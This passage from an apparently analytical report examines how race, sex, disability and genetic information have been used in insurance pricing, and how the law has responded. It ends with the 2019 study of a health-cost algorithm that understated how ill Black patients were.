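State laws and lawsuits had a limited role in ending race-based pricing. In *Lange v. Rancher* (1953), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a state-run life insurance fund that rejected all non-white applicants. The insurance commissioner cited the mortality of insured Black people, which was about 150% of that of insured white people. The court ordered him to use a race-neutral classification unless he could show that race itself was decisive. It noted evidence that properly screened Black applicants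 could have the same mortality as white ones. But the ruling covered only the state fund.

Heen argues that the private companies equalised prices across races mainly because scientists had rejected biological racism, civil rights groups were pressing them and the market was shifting. Falling mortality made this easier. Metropolitan's industrial rates from 1948 were better than both its old standard and substandard rates, so it could charge everyone the same without raising anyone's price. White customers still paid more than they would have under a separate table, but less than before. In the early 1960s, regulators and industry actuaries adopted a single industrial mortality table, built from the deaths of white policyholders with added margins to allow for the racial mix of customers. The margins spread the extra cost across the whole pool.

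Policies sold earlier remained in force at the old prices. In 1988, 22 insurers told state regulators that they were still collecting race-based premiums on these policies. An investigation in Florida led to the first large settlement, with American General, in 2000, and other settlements followed. CBS News' *Insurer Pays Back Blacks, Poor* reports that Florida investigators found several insurers charging Black customers up to a third more than white ones.

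| Insurer | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| American General | 2000 | $206 million in refunds and extra benefits, plus a $7.5 million fine |
| Life Insurance Company of Georgia and Southland Life | 2002 | $55 million, including $51 million for policyholders |
| MetLife | 2002 | $52 million to $90 million in benefits, plus up to $5 million for a scholarship fund |
| John Hancock | 2009 | $24.4 million |

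The settlement amounts vary by source. Insurance Journal (2000) put the American General settlement, which covered 9.1 million policyholders, at $214 million when a judge approved it. The figures for the two Atlanta insurers come from ThinkAdvisor's *Georgia Reports $55 Million Pact On Race-Based Policies* (2002). For MetLife, the range in the table comes from its *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* with state regulators, whereas ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife to Pay for Minority Overcharges in Missouri* (2002) gives the Missouri regulator's estimate of up to $160 million. That regulator counted about 1.8 million affected policies, so the agreement's maximum of $90 million averages about $50 a policy.

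MetLife admitted no wrongdoing. It decided whom to pay using the race records it had once used against these customers. Current policyholders listed as non-white in its electronic records qualified automatically. Most others had to file a claim, and nobody qualified if every document in the file that gave a race listed the insured person as white. If MetLife had destroyed its race data, it would have had much more trouble finding the people it had overcharged.

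### Sex in American workplace pensions

The American rulings on sex-based rates concern employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to discriminate "against any individual" in pay or conditions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court decided the central case in 1978, but actuaries were still debating what the law meant for sex-based rates at a Society of Actuaries discussion in 1981.

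In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the city's utility took almost 15% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because its actuaries had calculated that women would, on average, draw their pensions for longer. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that the practice violated Title VII because the statute protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have had lower take-home pay throughout their careers to fund years of retirement they never reached.

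The utility replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that some members of every insurance pool subsidise others, as when heavy smokers die early and so help pay for their colleagues' pensions, and that nobody calls this discrimination. It added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, but that a law against racial discrimination in employment could hardly allow lower take-home pay for that reason.

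The objection that a generalisation may be false of an individual applies to other rating factors as well as sex. Some smokers live to 95, yet they pay higher life insurance premiums because smokers die earlier on average. If this objection were enough to rule out a factor, insurers could not classify anyone. The difference between sex and smoking in *Manhart* is that Congress had included sex among the prohibited grounds of discrimination in Title VII.

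In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court extended the rule to retirement benefits. Arizona let employees save for retirement through private insurers that the state had selected. Men and women contributed equal amounts, but all the insurers offered women smaller monthly payments from an annuity, which converts savings into an income for life. The Court held that unequal payments were as unlawful as unequal contributions, and that the state was responsible even though it used outside companies. The option of taking a lump sum instead did not make the unequal annuities lawful.

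Neither ruling applies to insurance that people buy for themselves, and Heen notes that pricing by sex remained common in that market. An American woman can therefore have a sex-neutral pension through her employer and pay less than a man of the same age and health for a life policy she buys herself.

### Test-Achats and the European rule

A 2004 European Union directive on equal treatment in goods and services required insurers to charge men and women the same in new contracts from December 2007, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The exception had a review date but no end date. Belgium used it for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

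The EU Court of Justice struck down the exception in March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the EU's legislators had made equal premiums the directive's aim, and had therefore treated men and women as being in comparable situations for insurance. An exception with no time limit worked against that aim, and so conflicted with the equality guarantees in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court did not dispute that women live longer, or consider whether prices that reflect this are fair. Its conclusion depends on the premise that men and women are comparable, which it took from the directive.

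Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who had advised the Court on the case, argued more fully that life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, stress and habits, but that insurers use sex because it is easier to check. She compared this with using race. The comparison closely fits Metropolitan's 1950 report. It is weaker if part of the gap in life expectancy between men and women is biological, as many researchers believe, because better data on habits would not remove that part.

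Under the European Commission's December 2011 guidelines on the ruling, insurers may still ask customers their sex and use it to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance and target advertising. They may also consider sex when assessing another health risk, since a family history of breast cancer indicates a different risk for a man than for a woman. Insurers may price on variables correlated with sex if those variables are true risk factors in their own right. The Commission gives the example of car insurance, where an insurer may charge more for cars with powerful engines even if men buy more of them, but may not price by the driver's height or weight.

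An insurer can test a factor by checking whether it still predicts claims among men alone and among women alone. A factor can pass even if part of its effect on the price is not legitimate. The permitted feature in the earlier example of groups A and B would pass, although the blind price overstated its effect. A price formula that averages out the protected trait would correct the overstatement, but the guidelines do not require one.

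The directive does not cover workplace pensions, and a separate EU employment law still permits sex-based actuarial factors in some of them. The European rule is therefore strictest for insurance bought outside employment, which the American rule does not cover.

### What sex-neutral prices do

A sex-neutral rule raises the price of life insurance for women and lowers it for men. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 women and 3 in 1,000 men in a class will die this year, and each policy pays €100,000. Before expenses, separate prices are €200 for women and €300 for men. If half the customers are women, the single price is €250, which is 25% more for women and a sixth less for men. If some women then decline cover and men become 60% of customers, the price rises to €260. For annuities, the rule raises the price for men and lowers it for women, because the insurer pays more to people who live longer.

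The ruling's effect on prices is hard to measure because every EU insurer had to comply on the same date, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Men who wanted an annuity had a reason to buy before the deadline, and women had a reason to wait. Annuity prices also move with interest rates.

*Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) instead estimated the effect with a model, before the Court ruled. The paper studied Britain, where people with certain tax-favoured pension savings had to buy an annuity but could choose among types. The model, fitted to data on British annuity buyers, has long-lived and short-lived people, and the insurer cannot tell which type a person is. A larger share of women than men are long-lived.

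If everyone had to take the same inflation-proof annuity, a ban on pricing by sex would transfer 7.1% of retirement wealth from each man to each woman, or £7,140 on savings of £100,000. But insurers can also offer annuities that pay more in the early years and less later. These appeal to people who expect to die sooner, who are more often men, while people who expect to live long avoid them, so insurers can give the buyers better terms without knowing their sex. In the main version of the model, such annuities cut the transfer to 3.4%, or £3,390, undoing about half the effect of the ban.

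The ban also creates some waste, since short-lived people end up with annuities that protect them poorly if they reach old age. In the model, this waste is about 0.025% of retirement wealth, or £25 on £100,000. When contracts are limited to payments that rise or fall at a constant rate, the waste rises to 0.136% and the transfer falls to 2.3%. The mix of buyers matters more. If women make up only 30% of buyers, close to the real British share, each woman gains between 4.8% and 10.3%.

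Finkelstein and colleagues emphasise that these small costs depend on compulsory purchase. Men in the model cannot refuse to buy when their price gets worse. Since 2015, British retirees have been able to take their pension savings as cash, so men can now leave the pool and the cost estimate no longer describes that market. The estimate also may not hold for life insurance, which is mostly voluntary.

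Finkelstein and colleagues also expected that insurers might respond by pricing on occupation or home address, both of which can reveal sex or race. Metropolitan had already used addresses in this way.

### Whether an accurate predictor is a fair one

A 1950 memo by a Metropolitan employee warned that giving Black customers free access to standard rates would be "unfair discrimination against white policyholders". On the traditional insurance view, this argument has some merit. Objecting to race-based premiums even when the mortality tables were accurate therefore requires a principle other than actuarial fairness.

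One reply is that the race-based tables were accurate only for an insurer that collected little other data. Metropolitan could have looked at each applicant's job, income and health, but it kept using race because that was cheaper. This is a good argument against using race, and it gets stronger as data improve. But it does little to address the gap in prices, because a model with enough data on jobs, addresses and health could charge Black customers nearly as much as the old tables did, and its owner could say that every input was a real risk factor.

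Even where the law permits insurers to use a trait, their prices can be more accurate for some groups than for others. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Decisions with Factor Models*, applied a standard mortality model to Australian data that identified men and women. The model predicted women's mortality better than men's. For an annuity paying $100,000 a year for ten years, the typical pricing error differed between the sexes by roughly $10,000 to $20,000 at ages 55 to 80. An insurer that defends the use of sex on grounds of accuracy should therefore show how accurate its prices are for each sex.

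The other defence is that removing a predictor moves cost onto somebody else. It does, and in the British model the sums can be considerable. But pricing by a trait also puts a cost on people who did not choose that trait. Finkelstein and colleagues mention an older economic argument that equal prices insure people against being born into the expensive group. They also point out that couples may share their incomes, which would undo part of the transfer between men and women, and that a government could redistribute through taxes instead. How much cost moves, and whether those who bear it can leave the pool, are good reasons to choose one way of removing a trait over another. They did not justify keeping race, and they apply with more force to sex in a voluntary market, where people who leave may end up uninsured.

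### Exemptions for age and disability

Laws against discrimination often make exceptions for insurers. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets an insurer treat disabled people differently if it relies on relevant information from a reasonable source and acts reasonably. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects ordinary risk classification that is consistent with state law, unless the insurer uses it to evade the Act. In *Doukas v. MetLife* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire still called it a "novel question" whether and how the Act applied when MetLife refused a woman mortgage disability insurance.

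Ontario's Human Rights Code lets insurers distinguish by age, sex, marital status, family status and disability on "reasonable and bona fide grounds" in individual life, health and disability insurance. For workplace benefit plans, it allows distinctions based on a pre-existing disability that substantially increases the plan's risk. It has no such exemption for race.

Huggins, Murphy and Safeer (2024), in *Proxy Discrimination and Its Influence on Employee Benefit Plans*, argue that the disability exemption allows race to affect premiums indirectly. Insurers charge more for people with certain illnesses, some of which are more common in some racial groups. In Canadian data, diabetes is 2.3 times as common among South Asian adults as among white adults, and 1.9 times as common among Black adults. Insurers also adjust the price of a group plan to the group's past claims. An employer with a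 more diverse workforce could therefore pay more for the same benefits, which would penalise it for hiring fairly.

The pattern of illness is well documented, but Huggins and colleagues offer no data on premiums, and they present their argument as exploratory. "Proxy discrimination" is also too strong a term for their main example. Diabetes raises expected claims for people of every race, so charging more for it fits disparate impact better. The distinction affects the remedy, because an insurer can remove proxy discrimination by correcting a price, but this disparate impact would remain even if every price matched the customer's own risk exactly.

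Huggins and colleagues recommend that Ontario follow provinces without the exemption, and cite Alberta, Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and Quebec as models on disability. Quebec is a doubtful model, because its charter states that using health as a risk factor in insurance is not discrimination. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries would leave insurers free to use the data they have and make legislators responsible for any resulting inequality. Huggins and colleagues want insurers to share that responsibility, starting by collecting data on race, since Ontario cannot otherwise find out whether racial minorities pay more, or how much more.

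## Genetic test results and family history

American states banned race-based premiums that insurers were already charging, but lawmakers mostly acted on genetic tests before insurers were using them to discriminate. Green, Lautenbach and McGuire (2015), in *GINA, Genetic Discrimination, and Genomic Medicine*, call the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) the first American federal antidiscrimination law for an area with no well-documented history of widespread discrimination. Congress wanted people to take genetic tests and join research without fearing for their health insurance or their jobs. Other governments have since made similar rules for life insurers. Most of these rules bar insurers from using the test result but let them ask about diseases in the applicant's family, and a model can be used to infer from the answers much of what the test would have shown.

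### What GINA forbids health insurers

The U.S. Congress' *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2008), or GINA, bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, refuse an individual policy or exclude a condition as pre-existing. They may not require anyone to take a genetic test, or ask for or buy genetic information for underwriting. Genetic information includes a person's own tests, relatives' tests, genetic counselling, taking part in genetic research, and any disease that has appeared in relatives as distant as the fourth degree, such as a first cousin's child. An insurer therefore can't ask about the illnesses of an applicant's parents as a substitute for a test.

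GINA lets insurers price on a disease that has already appeared in the customer, although the Affordable Care Act later stopped health insurers from doing so. Under GINA, if an employee in a group plan develops an inherited disease, the insurer may raise the employer's premium for that illness, but may not raise it again because the employee's children might carry the gene.

GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. It amended health insurance statutes that already excluded long-term care cover as an "excepted benefit". Green and colleagues add that people see these products as more optional and commercial than health insurance, and that insurers openly price them by risk. Insurers also warned that customers who knew their genetic risks would cause a "death spiral" of adverse selection. In 2015 there was little evidence that life insurers were asking for genetic test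 results, but they routinely asked about family history.

### The rules for life insurers

The Florida Legislature extended the state's protection in 2020 with *An act relating to genetic information for insurance purposes*, which bars life and long-term care insurers from refusing, cancelling or limiting cover, or charging different premiums, because of genetic information. But the definition in the statute this act amended, *Genetic information for insurance purposes*, leaves out questions about family history. The Legislature also lets insurers consider a diagnosis in the applicant's medical record, even if a doctor made it from a genetic test.

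Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine, five years in prison or both, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Affirms the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act*. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2020 by five votes to four. Joly, Dalpé and colleagues argue in *Erring in Law and in Fact* that the decision was legally and scientifically mistaken. Insurance applicants must still disclose their family's medical history.

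Britain relies on an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI). Insurers that sign it never require a genetic test, and the only predictive test result they may ask for is for Huntington's disease, on life insurance applications above £500,000. According to the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), 93% of new life policies in 2024 were below that limit. Insurers may use tests that confirm a disease in someone with symptoms. They may also ask about relatives' health, although ABI's *Genetic testing* says applicants need not look for family history they don't know.

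Australia has the newest law. From 2019 its life insurers followed a voluntary moratorium, under which they could still ask for test results when cover exceeded certain limits, such as A$500,000 of death cover. In April 2026 Parliament replaced this with a statutory ban, which took effect on 8 October and was in force as of December 2026. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission enforces the ban, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, 2026, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*).

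According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), an insurer commits an offence under the Australian ban by seeking or using protected genetic information in underwriting, even if the information did not affect the outcome and even if an outside firm did the underwriting. An insurer also may not request an applicant's full medical records if they could include test results. But the ban does not protect the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a genetic relative.

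| Rule | Insurers covered | Predictive test results | Relatives' diagnosed diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINA (US, 2008) | Health | Barred | Barred |
| Florida (2020) | Life, long-term care | Barred | Allowed |
| Canada (2017) | All | Only with written consent | Allowed |
| UK code | Those that sign it | Barred, except favourable results and Huntington's tests above £500,000 | Allowed |
| Australia (2026) | Life | Barred, unless the applicant volunteers them and loses nothing by it | Allowed |

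The Australian ban covers decisions made from 8 October 2026. Tiller (2025) warned in *Ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results in life insurance*, a submission supported by more than 60 organisations, that customers already charged extra for a genetic result would keep paying it. Most Australian life policies are guaranteed renewable, so these surcharges could last for decades, as race-based premiums did in the United States.

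### Working out the result from a parent's diagnosis

Huntington's disease, a fatal disorder of the brain, shows the proxy problem most clearly. The gene that causes it is dominant, meaning that one copy is enough, so the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that a healthy 30-year-old without the gene has a 4% chance of dying during a 20-year policy, and one with the gene has a 40% chance. An insurer that can't see a test result but knows that the applicant's parent has Huntington's would estimate the risk as

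0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40% = 22%.

On a $100,000 policy, that one permitted answer raises expected claims from $4,000 to $22,000. The $22,000 is the blind price when the gene is the forbidden trait. It charges applicants without the gene $18,000 more than their expected claims and those with it $18,000 less. A model could learn the 22% risk from past deaths among people with an affected parent.

Other permitted facts can improve the estimate. Suppose 60% of carriers have symptoms by age 50. Of 100 people with an affected parent, 50 carry the gene, and 20 of those carriers are still healthy at 50. The 50 non-carriers are healthy too, so a healthy 50-year-old with an affected parent has a 20 in 70 chance of carrying the gene, or 29%.

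Medical care can reveal more than age does. Tiller gives the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited predisposition to cancer that is also dominant. People who know they have it may get a colonoscopy every year from the age of 30. Suppose 80% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers have yearly colonoscopies among 30-year-olds with an affected parent. Someone in this group who has yearly colonoscopies then has a 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%, probability of being a carrier, so the colonoscopies are nearly as informative as the genetic test.

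The check for sex proxies also works for family history: whether it still predicts claims among people with the same genetic test result. A family history of Huntington's disease is almost purely a proxy, because once an insurer knows whether someone carries the gene, a parent's diagnosis adds almost no information about that person's risk of the disease. A family history of heart disease is harder to classify, because relatives share diets, incomes and smoking habits as well as genes.

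### Where the bans leave gaps

Tiller asked the Australian government to protect genetic information that insurers infer from screening, prescriptions or clinical trials, citing reports that Canadian insurers had used such inferences to get around Canada's ban. The final Act's definition, as given by Regulation Tomorrow, covers tests and their results but does not mention inferences. Tiller also wanted the family history exception to cover only parents, siblings and children, the only relatives that the industry's code lets insurers ask about. The Act's exception covers any genetic relative.

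The exception for diagnoses causes a further problem because doctors sometimes give a name such as Lynch syndrome to a genetic risk in a healthy person. Tiller proposed that a "clinical diagnosis" should require signs or symptoms. The Act instead defines it as a doctor's diagnosis based on the patient's history, examination and relevant investigations, so an insurer might argue that a healthy carrier has already been diagnosed.

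The Australian law may be broader than GINA in another respect. Its definition of genetic testing, as set out in the Actuaries Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance*, includes analysing proteins, biomarkers or metabolites to predict disease risk. GINA excludes analyses of proteins and metabolites that do not detect genetic variants. Australian insurers may still use signs and symptoms, so they can probably use an ordinary cholesterol reading. It is less clear whether they could use a model that predicts disease from many blood proteins.

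When applicants disclose good results, they can also expose people who have bad ones. Britain and Australia let an applicant volunteer a favourable result, and in Britain this can offset a bad family history. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with Huntington's, and 40 have taken the test. Half of the 40 test negative, show their results and pay the standard price. Of the 80 applicants who remain, 50 carry the gene, so the average risk of carrying it has risen from 50% to 62.5%. If everyone took the test, only carriers would remain. The insurer could learn how risky the remaining group is from its claims, without asking who tested positive.

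Australian insurers recognised a version of this problem in 1999, when their trade association proposed a policy against offering cheaper cover for good genetic results. The stated aim was to avoid indirectly coercing people into testing. The competition regulator approved the policy in 2000, but by December 2016 the association's standard no longer included this commitment.

### Evidence on adverse selection

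Barring insurers from using genetic test results costs them money if people who learn that they are at high risk buy more cover. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2010) examined whether this happens with Huntington's disease and long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and care at home. Carriers of the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own such a policy. Among people from at-risk families who had been tested, those who tested positive also had more cover than those who tested negative, so family experience of the disease alone can't explain the difference.

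Green oversaw a study of people who learned that they had ApoE4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's disease. NPR (2013) reported that they were five times more likely than the average person to buy long-term care insurance. This comparison is weaker, because people who join a study of Alzheimer's genes may already have a relative with the disease, and so a reason to buy. Both studies also concern long-term care insurance, which is especially valuable to people who expect years of dementia or disability, so the effect on life insurance purchases may be smaller.

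Adverse selection raises claims only slightly if the gene is rare, even when carriers buy much more cover. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 carries a gene that makes their expected claims ten times higher, and carriers buy cover five times as often as everyone else. Average claims then rise by less than 0.4%. The economist Michael Hoy made the same argument in the Canadian debate, which Advisor.ca's *Does this genetic testing bill threaten the insurance industry?* covers. He argued that few people have such devastating information, and that insurers would still learn about a strong family history and charge for it. Letting insurers use family history therefore limits adverse selection, but it also weakens the ban, because they can still charge for some of the genetic risk.

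The industry's own figures are consistent with a small effect on insurers so far. Australian life insurers told the government that genetic test results led to worse terms in 90 cases in 2022, less than 0.05% of their underwriting decisions. But the moratorium already stopped them from asking for results on most policies, and the figure does not include people who bought extra cover without disclosing a result. British insurers have not applied to add another test to the list in over 20 years, and the UK government reports that they feel sufficiently protected. AGenDA's *Submission on the Contracts of Insurance Bill*, from New Zealand campaigners for a ban, calls the effect on insurers negligible. That is fair for rare genes but less certain for common ones.

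Polygenic scores add up the small effects of many common variants, so they give some information about almost everyone. Suppose a score identifies a fifth of the population whose expected claims are 1.5 times the average, and these people double their cover. Average claims per unit of cover rise by 8%, over twenty times the increase in the rare-gene example, although the score predicts much less about any one person than the rare gene does. Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger's *Genetic Risk Scores in Life Insurance Underwriting* (2022) found, in a sample of older Americans, that these scores could improve mortality prediction beyond conventional underwriting factors. An insurer's own data would therefore not fully protect it against people who buy more cover because of their scores.

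How much this matters depends on how many people get a score and whether they act on it. England's health service plans to study scores that combine genetic and other risks, then extend them to population testing over ten years. A customer with a bad score might also improve their diet or get screened, which would reduce claims. The Actuaries Institute lists these responses among the factors that make the eventual cost hard to predict.

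### What the bans are meant to achieve

British insurers point out that they usually assess a customer only once. A life policy can last 50 years, and for most policies the insurer can't change the terms later, so a mistake at the start is expensive. Green and colleagues accept that a market is unstable when only one side has the information. They expect that insurers outside GINA may eventually feel forced to test their customers, or that society may have to give up risk-based prices for these products.

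Geneticists worry more about people who avoid testing. In the MedSeq Project, a trial of genome sequencing, 25% of those who declined to take part gave fear of insurance discrimination as their main reason, even though the researchers had explained GINA to them. It is unclear how much a stronger ban would help. In a 2014 online survey, 30% of respondents said they were more worried about discrimination after reading a description of GINA. The British government has only anecdotal evidence that people delay tests because of insurance, and plans to collect more evidence.

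If the aim is to encourage testing, it makes sense to bar insurers from using genetic test results but let them use family history. A parent's illness affects the premium whether or not the applicant takes a test, so charging for it gives nobody a reason to avoid one. This rule doesn't help a healthy person with an affected parent, who pays more for a gene they may not have. People often receive follow-up care because of the test, so if a model raises premiums for yearly colonoscopies, they have a reason to avoid both the test and the screening that could save their lives. A ban meant to encourage testing should therefore also stop insurers from using such care to infer a result.

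The UK government recognises that AI can predict health accurately from existing data without a genetic test, but has so far committed only to monitoring developments. A regulator could measure the problem using research data such as UK Biobank, which holds genetic data and linked health records for 500,000 volunteers. It could run an insurer's model on volunteers who had consented, and compare prices for carriers and non-carriers whose relatives had the same diseases. Any difference would come from something other than family history, such as symptoms or follow-up care. Comparing only volunteers without symptoms would show how much knowing their result adds to people's prices.

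## A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Bans on genetic tests restrict a model's inputs, but a model can also be flawed because of what it predicts. In 2019, researchers described an American health algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost, while hospitals treated its score as a measure of how much care each patient needed. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, even though the developer had left race out of the inputs.

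The algorithm selected patients for extra care and did not price insurance or decide whom to cover. It is still relevant to underwriting because it used insurance claims to predict the next year's medical spending, which a health insurer would also predict to set an actuarially fair premium.

### The score and the patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for people over 65.

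The hospital used the score to select patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

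The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next. The inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs.

To measure illness, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's records. They also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. They checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. This is a calibration test, like the one Baumann and Loi recommend for premiums, but with illness as the outcome.

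### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at every score. Their diabetes was more severe by an amount that earlier research associates with 30% higher mortality.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to achieve this, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have.

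Doctors made the final decisions for most patients, but they corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores, at the rates doctors had enrolled them, would have given 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### How an accurate model understated need

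The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predictions with spending would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The gap arises because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than White patients on average, but they had 58% more chronic conditions. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. The health system spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

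Suppose treating a chronic condition costs $3,000 a year for White patients and $2,500 for Black patients, who get less care. Treating a White patient with four conditions then costs $12,000, but treating a Black patient costs that much only with 4.8 conditions. A model can predict this difference without data on race, because low spending last year is a good predictor of low spending this year. The more accurately it predicts cost, the more closely its predictions reflect the difference in care.

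Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that Black patients' interactions with doctors also contribute to the difference. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

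### Retraining on other targets

The researchers trained three models of their own in the same way, without using race, on two-thirds of the data. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in the remaining third of the data.

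| Target | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models perform similarly, while the Black share of the top group nearly doubles. That is a fair description of the model trained on avoidable cost. But the model trained on illness captures about a quarter less of total cost than the cost model, and about 40% more of the chronic conditions. That is a good trade-off for a programme meant to help sick people, but a finance department that used the illness model to forecast next year's claims would lose accuracy.

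The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients, so the result was probably not limited to one hospital's patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

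### When cost is the right target

Cost is the right target for an actuarially fair premium because the insurer pays for the care people receive. The original score would be a good basis for such a premium, since Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly equal costs.

Replacing cost with illness as the prediction target would make premiums less accurate and hurt Black customers. If an insurer charged the same price to everyone with the same number of conditions, Black customers would pay about $1,600 a year more than their claims and White customers about $200 less, assuming the sample's overall racial mix and the $1,801 gap at every level of illness. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests that developers who care mainly about cost can correct for health disparities within the model's objective. Raising the predicted cost of undertreated patients would bring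 them more help in a care programme, but in a pricing model it would charge them for care they had not received.

If Black patients started getting the same care as equally ill White patients, their claims would rise, and cost-based premiums set by a model trained on older records would be too low for them until the model was retrained. The insurer would also have a financial reason not to close the gap in care. In a solidarity-based system, premiums need not follow cost, although formulas that transfer money between insurers may still have to predict it.

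When an insurer or hospital is deciding who gets help, need is usually a better target than cost, though there are reasons to use cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But care management programmes don't generally reduce total spending. They work mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost is a more defensible target than total cost. Even a perfect measure of illness would be a stand-in, because the programme aims to help the patients who would benefit most, who may not be the sickest.

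Insurers have to keep pricing and care uses of algorithms separate within one company. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, a payer organisation reports using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care programmes, actuarial work and marketing. If the care department adopted a cost score that the actuaries had validated for pricing, the score would have a good record of accuracy, but for predicting cost rather than illness.

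### Later work on choosing a target

Obermeyer and co-authors later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. According to *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the playbook reports that algorithms with the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that have the right target but predict it badly for underserved groups. It advises developers to look at the target before the inputs, because an algorithm with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. If the target is right, race and postcode may even help the algorithm predict it better for everyone.

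That last claim is true, but inputs can still make the bias larger or smaller. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one gets less treatment because she lives far from any clinic. Adding distance to a cost model makes its predictions of cost more accurate and ranks the remote patient lower. A model without distance would rank the two equally, which is correct if the aim is to find the sick. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tests for such effects in the 2019 case by training a simple and a complex model on future cost, then judging both by how well they identify patients with at least three chronic diseases the following year.

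Measures of illness can be biased too. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a doctor will diagnose diabetes. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health characteristics, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. The model can predict diagnoses accurately for both groups and still underestimate Black patients' risk of the disease. Blood test results are a better target where researchers have tested everyone. The same problem affects the 2019 study's count of chronic conditions, which relied on diagnoses in the records. If doctors had missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap was wider than the one the study found.

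Even a model trained on recorded deaths can give misleading predictions. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) discusses a model that the researcher Rich Caruana trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A second algorithm, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved lives. A doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would endanger those patients. The doctor needs to know who would die if all patients received the same care, which the records don't show.

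A life insurer can still price from recorded deaths, as long as the care people get doesn't change. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for mismatches between the recorded outcome and the one people care about. Whether there is a mismatch depends on the decision, so a record that is a sound target for an insurer can be dangerous for a hospital to use.

### The federal rule on decision tools

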